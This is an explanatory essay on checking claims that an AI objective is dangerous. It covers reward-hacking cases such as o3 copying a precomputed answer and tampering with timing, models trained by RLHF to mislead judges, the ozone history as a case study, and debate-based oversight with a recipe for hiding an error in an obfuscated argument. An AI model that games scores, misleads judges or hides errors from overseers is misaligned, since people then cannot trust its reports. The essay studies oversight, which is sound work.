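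METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, collected examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's o3 model had to make a calculation run faster. The scoring program had already computed the correct answer for comparison, so o3 wrote code that found this answer in the computer's memory and returned it. It also interfered with how the program measured time. As a result, o3 received an excellent score without making the calculation faster.

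A sceptic can check whether this exploit works by running the submitted code. In the notation used for the weak danger claim, one run establishes that G(π) ≥ θ. The checker doesn't have to defend a world model M, because the test environment is the whole world in which the plan operates. Inspecting the code shows that it copies the answer instead of computing it. The code itself is the witness, so a persuasive explanation can't change the result of running it.

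AI systems seem to find exploits more easily when they can see more of the objective. METR found that o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that o3 cheated more on the research tasks because it could see the entire scoring function. The two sets of tasks also differed in other ways, which may account for some or all of the gap. If METR's explanation is right, a system should find exploits more easily when given the exact objective than when given a loose description.

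Running an exploit doesn't always show whether it is cheating. A surprising shortcut may be a legitimate solution that the task's designers would have welcomed, and then someone has to judge what they wanted. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this judgement by altering the automatic tests for programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. No program could both follow the instructions and pass the tests, so any program that passed must have broken the instructions. GPT-5 passed about three quarters of the tasks in one version. The researchers could count exploits without judging each one, because they had decided beforehand which outcomes were unacceptable.

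People overlook very simple exploits too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined τ-bench, which tests how well AI systems handle customer-service requests. Some of the requests are impossible, and the correct response is to leave the customer's records unchanged, so an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks. People noticed this flaw, not an AI, but like Rahwan's IVF example, it is hard to think of and easy to understand. Unlike Rahwan's example, it is also easy to confirm, because anyone can submit an agent that does nothing and check its score.

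These experiments also provide evidence for something like the strong danger claim, which concerns the plan a system would actually choose. METR ran o3 many times and counted the scoring exploits. The count applies only to that model in those environments, but it doesn't require a proof about all possible plans.

Letting o3 cheat wastes only some computing time, but many dangerous plans can't be tested so safely. Nobody can release a catalyst into the sea to learn whether it would use up the oxygen, so the test has to be run in a simulation, and people can then dispute whether the simulation is accurate. Exploits show that systems pursuing written objectives find plans that the people who wrote the objectives missed, and that people can recognise those plans once they see them work. They provide much less evidence about whether people would recognise a plan from a description alone.

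### Answers that a checker can look up

Some claims fall between those checked by running something and those checked by reading, because the checker can compare their conditions with published facts. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, measured the effort of finding an answer and of checking one. They gave AI systems hard questions that required searching the web, such as one asking for a 1992 video game whose series met several obscure conditions. A system may have to consider a huge number of candidates to find the game, but it can check a proposed game by looking up the release date and each of the other facts.

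The researchers counted how often each system used its search tool. On BrowseComp, a set of especially difficult questions, the GLM-4.5 model averaged 75.3 searches to find an answer and 18.0 to check one. This roughly fourfold difference is useful but far smaller than the one in the exam timetable example, where finding a solution takes billions of years and checking one takes a fraction of a second. On the easier GAIA questions, another model, K2, needed 6.2 searches to find an answer and 5.8 to check it, so checking had almost no advantage.

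Extra searches also helped more when they were spent on checking answers than on finding new ones. With eight attempts at each question, GLM-4.5's accuracy was 35.7%. Another 560 searches for answers raised it to 40.8%, while about 100 searches spent checking the existing answers raised it to 45%. However, checking was unreliable, and the system sometimes failed to choose a right answer it had already found. Over 32 attempts, it produced the right answer at least once for 67% of the questions, but even its strongest version chose the right one for only 54%.

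A checker can look up parts of a danger claim in the same way, such as the quantities in the ocean calculation. But each BrowseComp question lists all its conditions and has an answer that somebody has already published. A danger claim may depend on a number nobody has measured, or leave out a condition that would make the plan fail.

### Critiques judged by reading

A checker who can neither run a claim nor look up its parts has to read it and judge. In the best-known early experiment on this, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries. Each summary answered a question about a passage, and the model pointed out flaws such as false statements or important omissions. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them. The critiques also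 helped with summaries that human writers had deliberately made misleading.

The study compared models' ability to generate good answers, to discriminate good answers from bad ones, and to critique answers by pointing out what is wrong so that a person can see it. A model that discriminates better than it generates could improve by rejecting its own worse answers. A model that discriminates better than it critiques detects that something is wrong but can't, or doesn't, say what.

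Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. But the models were better at recognising flawed answers than at explaining the flaws in a critique, and this gap did not appear to shrink as they grew. A finder with the same gap could recognise an objective as dangerous without being able to supply the plan and its steps. The checker would then receive a warning with no plan to check, which is the kind of unsupported intuition that Leike proposed to discard.

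The experiment also favoured the checkers because they had the passage in front of them, and it contained everything needed to judge a critique. If the model wrote that a summary had left out a character's death, they could find the death in the text. A claim that an AI's goal has a dangerous implication is about the world, so a checker has no passage that settles it.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues extended the approach by training a model to find mistakes in computer code. They trained it partly on bugs that contractors had inserted and described, so the right answers were known. On naturally occurring mistakes, human judges preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases, and the model caught more bugs than the reviewers did. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with it caught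 about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones, but some false claims still got past them, even though they were paid to examine the code.

A finder trained on readers' judgements may get worse without the readers noticing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), trained models on human approval and then gave people between three and ten minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. People were judging answers rather than critiques, and under tight time limits, but a checker with an afternoon to assess a long causal argument about atmospheric chemistry may be under comparable pressure.

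AI critics have struggled particularly with scientific papers, which are probably more like an argument about a catastrophe than summaries are. For *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), Son, Hong and colleagues collected 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best system they tested, o3, found 21.1% of these errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched one on the list. Newer models would probably do better. Some of the unmatched reports may also have been right, since a paper can contain errors that nobody has noticed. But somebody would have to work through the paper to check each report, and the critic was meant to save that effort.

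Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, argues that papers are hard to check partly because they are written as prose. An author starts with a structure of claims, evidence and assumptions, and turns it into a narrative that leaves much of the structure out. Each reader who wants to check the paper must then rebuild that structure separately. AI has made plausible papers much easier to write without making them correspondingly easier to check. Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve this, because anyone who benefits from plausible but unreliable work can keep using a worse system.

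Ma proposes publishing a "blueprint" alongside each paper that records its claims, evidence and assumptions and how they depend on one another, so that reviewers could examine one short argument at a time. The proposal comes with a prototype but no measurements of the time it saves, and someone has to do the extra work of breaking the argument up correctly. A danger claim that lists its plan and causal steps is already a simple blueprint. A chemist can check the reaction and a physiologist can check the effect of the missing oxygen, without either having to follow the whole argument. This doesn't help if the finder has left out an assumption that both specialists would have rejected.

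Stenberg's complaints about AI reports suggest that length by itself makes a report harder to check. He says that they now run to hundreds of lines, are repetitive, and are too long even when the problem is simple. They are mostly accurate, and many include code that reproduces the problem, so he can run that instead of working through the prose. A checker with nothing to run would have to read every line and decide which ones mattered.

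### Lists of possible harms

Language models can also list what might go wrong with a product or policy, which looks most like a finder's job. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that takes a plan to deploy an AI product, combines the people the product could affect with the ways it could misbehave, and writes the start of a short story for each combination. Crowd workers and a language model then complete the stories by describing a harm. For five products, this produced 4,113 descriptions of harms. Using both people and the model gave a more varied collection than using either alone.

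The researchers judged whether the examples were meaningful and interviewed nine professionals who work on responsible AI. The professionals found harms and affected groups that they believed they would not have thought of themselves. They also noted that the system might replace the work of thinking up harms with the demanding work of reviewing them. It produced more than 800 harms per product. At five minutes per harm, one person would need about 340 hours to review the harms for all the products, and five minutes is not long enough to establish whether a harm would happen.

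*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that shows similar lists to people building AI applications. It reads the instructions they have written for a language model, shows news articles about related incidents, and suggests uses, affected people and possible harms, all of which the user can edit. In a study with 42 participants, those who had used the tool became better at identifying harms on their own and found it more useful than existing resources. The news articles provide some evidence because they show that something similar has happened before, but they don't show that it would happen with the new application. There would be no such article for a catastrophe without precedent.

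Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos applied the idea to a law in *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024). GPT-4 wrote stories about harms that generative AI might cause, then rewrote them as if transparency rules were in force. The 234 people who rated the stories on qualities such as severity and plausibility thought the rules would reduce harms to workers and to well-being but would do little for social cohesion or security. These ratings measure what people expect of the law and cannot establish whether it would have those effects.

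None of the three studies tested whether the harms would actually follow if somebody deployed the product or passed the law. The researchers asked whether the harms were meaningful, useful, severe or plausible. Those are reasonable measures for a tool meant to make designers think, but they can be misleading when the aim is to check whether a claimed danger is real. Many readers of the Times presumably found Russell's story about the oceans plausible, and it came from a leading computer scientist, but the most obvious chemical reaction that fits it fails a ten-minute calculation. A real danger could also get a low rating because it sounds absurd.

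For ordinary harms, researchers could test whether a model's predictions are true by giving it a description of a product from before its launch, asking for a list of harms and comparing the list with what happened over the next few years. The products would have to be newer than the model's training data, or the model might recall the news instead of predicting it. Researchers would also have to decide how specific a prediction must be, since "some users may lose money" is true of almost any product. A predicted harm that never appeared might also have been a real implication that somebody prevented.

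Such a test could show whether a finder predicts lost jobs, biased decisions or children spending too long online well. It would be weaker evidence about whether the finder could predict extinction, because the finder would be extrapolating from harms with many precedents to one that has never happened. The people grading its predictions would also have learned what a correct warning looks like only from cases in which somebody survived to record the outcome.

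## How the length of a causal chain affects checking

Ordinary harms, such as a biased decision, are usually a step or two away from the product that causes them. The route from an objective to a catastrophe is likely to be longer, and each extra step is another chance for the claim that one leads to the other to be wrong. If each of n steps holds independently with probability p, the whole chain holds with probability pⁿ. This is about 61% for fifty steps at 99% each, and about 21% for thirty steps at 95% each. A claim can therefore be probably false even though an expert would call every step in it very likely.

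*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a study of scientific assessments of very unlikely disasters, gives some evidence about how often single steps fail. Hospitals get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on the calculation. Risk analysts have more time to correct their mistakes, and the paper suggests one error per thousand simple calculations as a reasonable guess for them. At that rate, a claim that rests on 100 calculations has about a 90% chance of containing no errors.

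Arithmetic is only one source of error. Ord and his co-authors separate an argument's theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations, and all three have to be good enough. In the mass balance for the ocean catalyst, the theory and calculations are sound, but the model leaves out the carbonate on the seabed.

### The checker's own mistakes

Suppose a checker examines the 30-step chain one step at a time, wrongly rejects 2% of true steps and misses 10% of false ones. If the chain passes, the probability that it is sound rises from 21% to 85%. But a correct warning, in which every step is true, has only a 55% chance of passing, and with 100 steps that chance falls to 13%. The checker can reduce these losses by letting the finder answer each objection, but this takes more work and gives a persuasive finder more opportunities to talk the checker into accepting false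 steps. The calculation assumes that all false steps are equally easy to spot, which would not be true of an argument built to hide its error.

Rejecting a chain doesn't show that the catastrophe won't happen. Ord and colleagues write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, and then:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

If a reassuring report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. A checker who dismisses a danger claim is also arguing for safety, and that argument can be flawed.

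### Steps that depend on one another

Multiplying the same p for every step is correct only if the steps are independent. In general, the calculation requires the probability of each step given that all the earlier ones hold. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) points out that assuming independence gives too low an answer when one step makes the next more likely. For example, if two steps each have a probability of 80%, assuming independence gives 64% for the pair. If the second step's probability rises to 95% once the first has happened, the correct figure is 76%.

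The difference can be large in a long chain. Thirty steps might all rest on one simulation that has a 95% chance of being accurate. If they all hold when it is accurate and all fail when it isn't, the chain has a 95% chance of holding, compared with 21% if the steps were independent. Each step could also have a 95% chance of holding while the failures are spread out so that at least one step always fails. So if we know only that each step has a 95% chance of holding, the chain's chance could be anywhere from 0 to 95%.

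A true claim is easy to dismiss when it is split into many steps. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone divides an event into many parts, slightly underestimates the probability of each and arrives at a tiny total. If each of thirty steps had a probability of 99%, the chain would have a 74% chance of holding. A checker who cautiously estimated 95% for each step would put that chance at 21%, even though each estimate would look reasonable on its own.

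Checkers' errors can depend on one another as well. Someone who misunderstands atmospheric chemistry may pass several bad steps for the same reason.

### One chain or several routes

A causal chain fails if any link fails, but a claim supported by several complete chains to the same harm fails only if every chain does. If three independent chains each have a 21% chance of holding, there is about a 51% chance that at least one holds.

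When several routes support a claim, the checker can accept it after confirming any one of them, but must refute all of them to reject it. *Rigorous Deductive Argumentation for Socially Relevant Issues* (2015) describes a similar choice in a criminal trial. If the prosecution agrees that its case depends on all of its reasons, it can argue for each separately, but the defence then only has to attack the weakest. If each reason supports the verdict independently, refuting one only weakens the case.

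Routes are often less independent than they look. If all three end with the claim that people cannot survive the change in the air, and that claim has a 50% chance of being true, adding more routes that rely on it cannot raise the total above 50%. A long list of unlikely routes can also inflate the estimate if each one is overrated. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give about a 10% chance of harm, but someone who rated each at 10% would arrive at 65%.

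### Why detail is persuasive

The statement "the plan will use up the oxygen in the air" is at least as likely to be true as "the plan will use up the oxygen in the air with a catalyst that turns nitrogen into acid", because the first is true whenever the second is. Yet people sometimes judge the more detailed statement more likely, an error that Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* explains. The added detail supplies a cause, which makes the event easier to imagine, and a reader can mistake a coherent story for a probable one.

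A vague claim is more likely to be true than a detailed one, but it gives a checker nothing to test. The checker can partly solve this problem by separating what the plan specifies from what the claim predicts. For example, a finder may stipulate that the system releases a catalyst in the Pacific in March. These details make it less likely that a system would ever carry out exactly this plan, but they don't make the implication less real. Only the predicted consequences add steps that could turn out to be false.

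### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

The history of the ozone layer shows what checking a long causal chain involves. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that companies sold as refrigerants and aerosol propellants. In the early 1970s, the British scientist James Lovelock detected one of them in air samples from England to Antarctica. According to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, he and his colleagues wrote in 1973 that the compounds presented "no conceivable hazard".

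Rowland (2006), in *Stratospheric ozone depletion*, recalls asking what eventually happened to these molecules. Mario Molina joined his group in 1973 to work on the problem, and neither man had significant experience in atmospheric chemistry. In 1974 they proposed roughly this chain:

- Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs. They don't dissolve in rain, react with the usual oxidants or absorb the sunlight that reaches them there.
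- Over decades they drift up to about 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone.
- Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms.
- Each chlorine atom destroys many ozone molecules because the reactions regenerate it.
- If emissions continue, the ozone layer thins and more ultraviolet light reaches living things on the ground.

The chlorine step consists of two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

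ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom that enters the first reaction comes out of the second, ready to start again.

### Testing the links separately

Critics doubted that CFCs could reach the stratosphere, since one of the main ones is 4.7 times as heavy as air. In 1975 two research groups tested both the drift upwards and the breakdown by sending up balloons with empty containers that opened at set pressures and brought back samples. The amounts of CFC at each height closely matched the profile that Molina and Rowland had calculated the year before, including the sharp fall where ultraviolet light should destroy it.

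The first link, that nothing destroys CFCs in the lower atmosphere, was harder to test because nobody can list every process that might. Researchers instead compared the total amount that manufacturers had released with the amount still in the air. Any process that removed CFCs would show up as a shortfall, even if nobody had thought of it. Measurements over the following decades gave average lifetimes of 45 and 100 years for the two main compounds, within the ranges that Molina and Rowland had estimated. Rowland reports that nobody has found a significant sink in the lower atmosphere.

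Scientists could measure the speed of the chlorine reactions in a laboratory. None of these tests required waiting for the ozone layer to thin.

### Estimates that rose and fell

Combining the links to calculate how much ozone would disappear proved much harder. Jacobs (1980) reported in *New assessments of ozone depletion* that a panel of the US National Research Council had more than doubled the council's earlier estimate in 1979, while a British government report considered such figures to be of doubtful significance. Later estimates fell again. Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues give several of them in *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter of a 1985 international assessment. The figures below are based on different assumptions about emissions, and all are estimates of the eventual loss.

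| Year | Body | Loss of ozone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | US National Research Council | 7.5% | Jacobs |
| 1979 | US National Research Council | 16.5% | Jacobs |
| 1981 | World Meteorological Organization | 5–9% | Johnston and colleagues |
| 1982 | US National Academy of Sciences | 5–7% | *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* |
| 1984 | US National Research Council | 2–4% | Johnston and colleagues |

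Changing assumptions about emissions don't explain most of the movement. A group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory repeatedly recalculated the same scenario, with emissions fixed at their 1974 rate, and got losses of 14% in 1975, 7% in 1977, 19% in 1979, 5% in 1981, 4% in 1984 and 7% in 1985. The later swings came mainly from new measurements of reactions involving hydroxyl, a fragment of the water molecule. Hydroxyl isn't part of either of the two chlorine reactions, but it frees chlorine that would otherwise stay harmless in hydrochloric acid. So a link in a causal chain can be correct even though its strength depends on something outside the chain.

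The Livermore group also calculated the effect of a large fleet of aircraft releasing nitrogen oxides in the stratosphere. The result was a 10% loss of ozone in 1974, a 4% gain in 1978 and a 7% loss by 1981. Anyone checking a claim that the aircraft were dangerous against the current model would have had to reverse the verdict twice. For CFCs alone, the revisions changed the size of the loss but never turned it into a gain. When modellers also let methane, nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide increase, however, some models gave almost no change in total ozone.

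### The Antarctic surprise

In May 1985, Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was falling sharply each spring. Average October readings fell from 300 to 320 Dobson units, the standard measure of the ozone overhead, in the 1960s to below 200 by 1984. Johnston and colleagues summarised the loss as 5 to 30%, depending on the season, but one of the models in their chapter gave a loss of 2 to 3% at the pole. They had warned readers not to be unduly surprised if a calculated loss of 7% became 4% or 12% within three years. Farman's result was far outside that range, and Johnston and colleagues could only recommend giving it close attention.

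The models had left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. In the dark Antarctic winter, the stratosphere becomes cold enough for clouds to form, and on them two fairly harmless chlorine compounds react to produce chlorine gas:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms. Johnston's panel knew that the reaction that produces the gas was very slow in open air and fast on the walls of laboratory vessels. The panel discussed whether something similar happened on droplets in the stratosphere, but left it out because nobody had measured how fast it would be.

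One of the reactions from 1974 also barely occurs in the polar lower stratosphere in early spring, because ClO has so few free oxygen atoms to react with. Instead, two ClO molecules join, and sunlight breaks up the pair and frees the chlorine. Crutzen (2004), in *Ozone Hole*, explains that this ozone loss grows with the square of the amount of ClO, so six times the natural amount of chlorine destroys ozone 36 times as fast.

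A checker who had tested, in Antarctica, each link of the 1974 causal chain for ozone loss would have found a broken link and might have concluded that the ozone there was safe, when it was disappearing faster there than anywhere else. A missing step can make a harm smaller or larger, so it counts against a claim of danger only if it makes the harm smaller.

Some scientists suspected that natural changes in the Antarctic atmosphere were causing the ozone loss. Expeditions in 1986 and 1987 found large amounts of chlorine monoxide (ClO) at the heights where ozone was disappearing. An aircraft that flew into the polar air on 23 August 1987 recorded high ClO but almost normal ozone. By 16 September, about two thirds of the ozone at that altitude had gone, and ozone was lowest where ClO was highest. The high ClO came before the ozone loss, which is good evidence that the chlorine caused it.

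Molina and Rowland's account of the chemistry was incomplete, but their warning was correct, and the original mechanism was right where it applied. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* notes that observers reported losses in the upper stratosphere in the late 1980s, as the theory had predicted. It calculates that today's satellites could have detected human damage there by the late 1950s from carbon tetrachloride, a solvent that also releases chlorine. In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015) used a simulation to show that losses would have been much larger without the 1987 treaty limiting CFCs.

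### What the confirmation cost

Two people proposed the causal chain after about a year of work, funded partly with money moved from another project. Confirming it took 13 years, balloon flights, a worldwide network of instruments, many modelling groups and three polar expeditions. On those figures, checking the chain took far more time and resources than finding it.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates how hard checking was relative to finding. Molina and Rowland relied on decades of earlier chemistry and on Lovelock's detector, and Lovelock had the measurements but saw no danger. Much of the later work also went into estimating how large the loss would be. Another chemist could have compared the proposed reactions with published rates in days or weeks, and the balloons tested two important links within about a year. But that quick check assumed the existing world model was correct, and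 the hard part was discovering where it was wrong.

Governments acted before the checking was complete. The United States banned CFCs in aerosol sprays in 1978, while the estimates were still rising and falling, and countries signed the treaty on the day of that September flight.

### Which long chains stay checkable

Researchers could check the ozone chain because they could test its links one at a time without causing the disaster. Suppose a chain has six links that each look 80% likely, which gives the whole chain a 26% chance of holding. If experiments raise three of the links to 99%, that chance nearly doubles to 50%. If any of the three clearly fails, there is no need to test the rest. When every link depends on the whole plan being under way, the checker can't test them one at a time and stop at the first failure, and so learns little until the end.

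The second route to ozone loss, through the polar clouds, also mattered because it kept the danger real where part of the first route failed. If a chain has 30 steps, each 95% likely to hold, the whole chain has a 21% chance of holding. Slightly better evidence that raised every step to 96% would increase that to 29%. An equally doubtful but independent second route would bring the chance that at least one route holds to 38%. Raising every step to 99% would increase the first chain's chance to 74%, but that requires 30 steps that somebody can test. If nobody can test them, the finder would do better to search for another route to the same harm than to add detail to the one it has.

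## Long arguments whose errors nobody can locate

A checker who cannot test thirty causal links might ask a second AI to look for the weak one. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, which uses this idea by having two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) describes the hope that a debater will tell the truth if it knows its opponent can catch a lie and refute it convincingly. The judge then only has to follow the refutation.

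Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, gave an everyday example on the podcast AXRP (2021). Two models each suggest a holiday destination and criticise the other's suggestion. One points out that the traveller's passport wouldn't be ready in time, which the traveller can check without comparing every possible trip.

Debate can also narrow down a very long argument. Suppose a debater claims that a million-step calculation ends in a certain answer. The debater reports the state at the halfway point, and its opponent says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this with that half, and after 20 rounds a single step remains for the judge to check. The method resembles Bylander's midpoint search for plans. Irving and his co-authors proved that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE through a debate of this general kind.

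Perfect play requires unlimited computing power. The opponent has to know which half of the argument contains the mistake, but a real AI may know only that there is one somewhere. The researchers hoped AI systems would understand their subjects well enough to find the right half anyway.

### The 2020 experiments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports a test of debate with people in place of the AI systems. They debated physics problems, such as one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. In each debate, one person defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one. The researchers recruited judges online. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debated problems would be hard for them.

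Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters steered the discussion away from their weak points, so the new rules required each side to state a set of claims, and the next round focused on one of them. Others used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them. If the debater were an AI, its opponent could question a saved copy that had not seen the debate after the ambiguous statement. People can't be copied, so one proposed substitute was a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

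These rules didn't help against obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that reach a wrong conclusion through an error neither side can locate. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics question they studied, and it would look just like an honest argument. In their examples, finding the flaw seemed to require examining every claim.

Honest arguments were long too. When the researchers wrote out two of them, each had around 30 claims before it was half finished. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on the smallest claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

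### A recipe for hiding an error

Their recipe for an obfuscated argument starts with an answer that the debater must defend, whether or not it is true. The debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest expert would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater asserts that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends each assertion by repeating the process.

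In formal logic the recipe works exactly. Let F be the false claim and A a statement that has a 50% chance of being true. The debater asserts:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two assertions is false, and nobody can say which without knowing whether A is true. The debater then defends each with a new uncertain statement, which gives four assertions, one of them false, then eight, and so on. After ten rounds, one of 1,024 assertions is false. A judge who examined 20 of them at random would have about a 2% chance of finding it, and would have to examine 973 for a 95% chance.

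The recipe needs statements that neither debater can settle, such as claims about the factors of a large number. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. The honest debater says that RSA-2048 has prime factors smaller than itself because it fails a quick test for prime numbers, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it.

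The honest debater knows that at least one of those claims is false. If it could always tell which, it could keep narrowing the range until it found a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to factor numbers of this size. So it can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test is reliable.

A long argument therefore looks almost the same to the judge whether it is honest or dishonest. In both cases, one side says the argument is probably free of flaws, and the other says it probably has one but can't point to it. The steps the judge checks are all correct in an honest argument and nearly all correct in a dishonest one.

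Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so the failure to find one is evidence for the proof. They saw no such difference between the honest and dishonest physics arguments. Mathematicians have also trusted faulty proofs for years. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted until Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that it was wrong.

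A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the other side's argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step. She worried that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many physics problems and sensing that a certain approach makes things messy. Such a suspicion may be good evidence, but it is hard to defend step by step to a layperson.

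### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. The letters stand for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin supplies a proof, and Arthur, who has polynomial time and may toss coins, checks it. A yes-or-no question is in MA if it meets two conditions:

- When the answer is yes, there is a proof of polynomial length that Arthur accepts with a probability of at least 2/3.
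- When the answer is no, Arthur accepts any proof, however cunning, with a probability of at most 1/3.

Arthur can make his chance of error very small by repeating the check. MA is essentially NP with a checker who can use randomness, and Merlin's proof is a witness, like the exam timetable.

This was a large step down from PSPACE. One reader proposed that each debater write out its whole argument beforehand, so that the opponent could quote any passage that lacked support. Barnes agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write out, the ones MA covers. Barnes and Christiano point out that if the judge can check that many steps, nobody needs an elaborate debate. An AI trained to imitate a human checker could read both arguments in full.

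Debate could still help people verify arguments that are too large for them to understand unaided, because an AI can write and check far more than a person can. But the arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used to train the AI. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments. An expert can often have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer but be unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could verify step by step.

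### False alarms and false reassurance

A finder could use the recipe to support a false alarm. Suppose Russell's catalyst is harmless, but the finder claims it is lethal and divides that claim into hundreds of subclaims about reaction rates, ocean currents and the mixing of the air, nearly all of them true. An opponent with long experience of similar reactions may be confident that the conclusion is wrong but unable to say which subclaim is false.

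The opponent may be able to refute the finder's conclusion without addressing the argument for it. The mass balance refuted the nitric-acid version of the ocean story regardless of how the catalyst worked. If the judge can check every step of a short refutation like this, the judge can conclude that the long argument contains an error, even if nobody ever finds the error. Not every false alarm will have such a short refutation.

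A false claim that an AI's objective is safe has almost the same form as the claim that RSA-2048 has no factors. Someone defending the objective sorts the possible plans into groups, asserts that no group contains a catastrophic plan, and then sorts each group into smaller ones. If an opponent can name a catastrophic plan, the debate can turn to that plan. The difficulty arises when the opponent, like OpenAI's critique models, detects a problem it can't explain. It can then tell the judge only that there is a danger somewhere, which an opponent with a baseless suspicion would also say.

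### Prover-estimator debate

In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate that avoids obfuscation by making the debaters write out the full argument. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) is meant to still allow a long argument to be narrowed down, without requiring anyone to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, divides the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each is to be true.

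*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the full procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
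4. A random draw from those probabilities marks each subclaim as true or false, and the rules work out whether the main claim would then be true. The result is compared with the estimator's earlier probability, and the prover gains or loses points.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. When the claims are small enough, a human judge decides whether the last one is true, and that decision replaces the random draw.

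Suppose the estimator gave the main claim a 90% probability, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%. A prover that said "too high" gains, on average, 0.3 points times the round's stake, and the estimator loses the same amount. A prover that said "too low" loses that much instead. The stakes rise from round to round, so an estimator that lies early and is caught late loses more than it gained. The prover also receives a small reward at the start if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability.

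Suppose the prover defends a false claim by dividing it into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover chooses is probably true, so the estimator is wrong by only about 10 percentage points. If the prover does this again, the error falls to about one point in the next round. The prover gains very little because its payoff depends on the size of the error, and the estimator never has to find the flaw.

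The theorem covers both honest and dishonest provers. Let d be the number of levels of subclaims and ρ a number that measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. If the prover can answer all its subclaims correctly, and the argument is no more sensitive than ρ allows, it can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator, however powerful. For any prover, honest or not, there is also an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to at most:

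P(the prover's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η

Here η is a small number that the estimator can reduce by computing more. A prover that often lies therefore gets less reward than an honest one, as long as the estimator is good enough.

The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each division. That term is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so each division must have only a few subclaims. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The method that constructs it needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that ordinary training would find an estimator that works as well.

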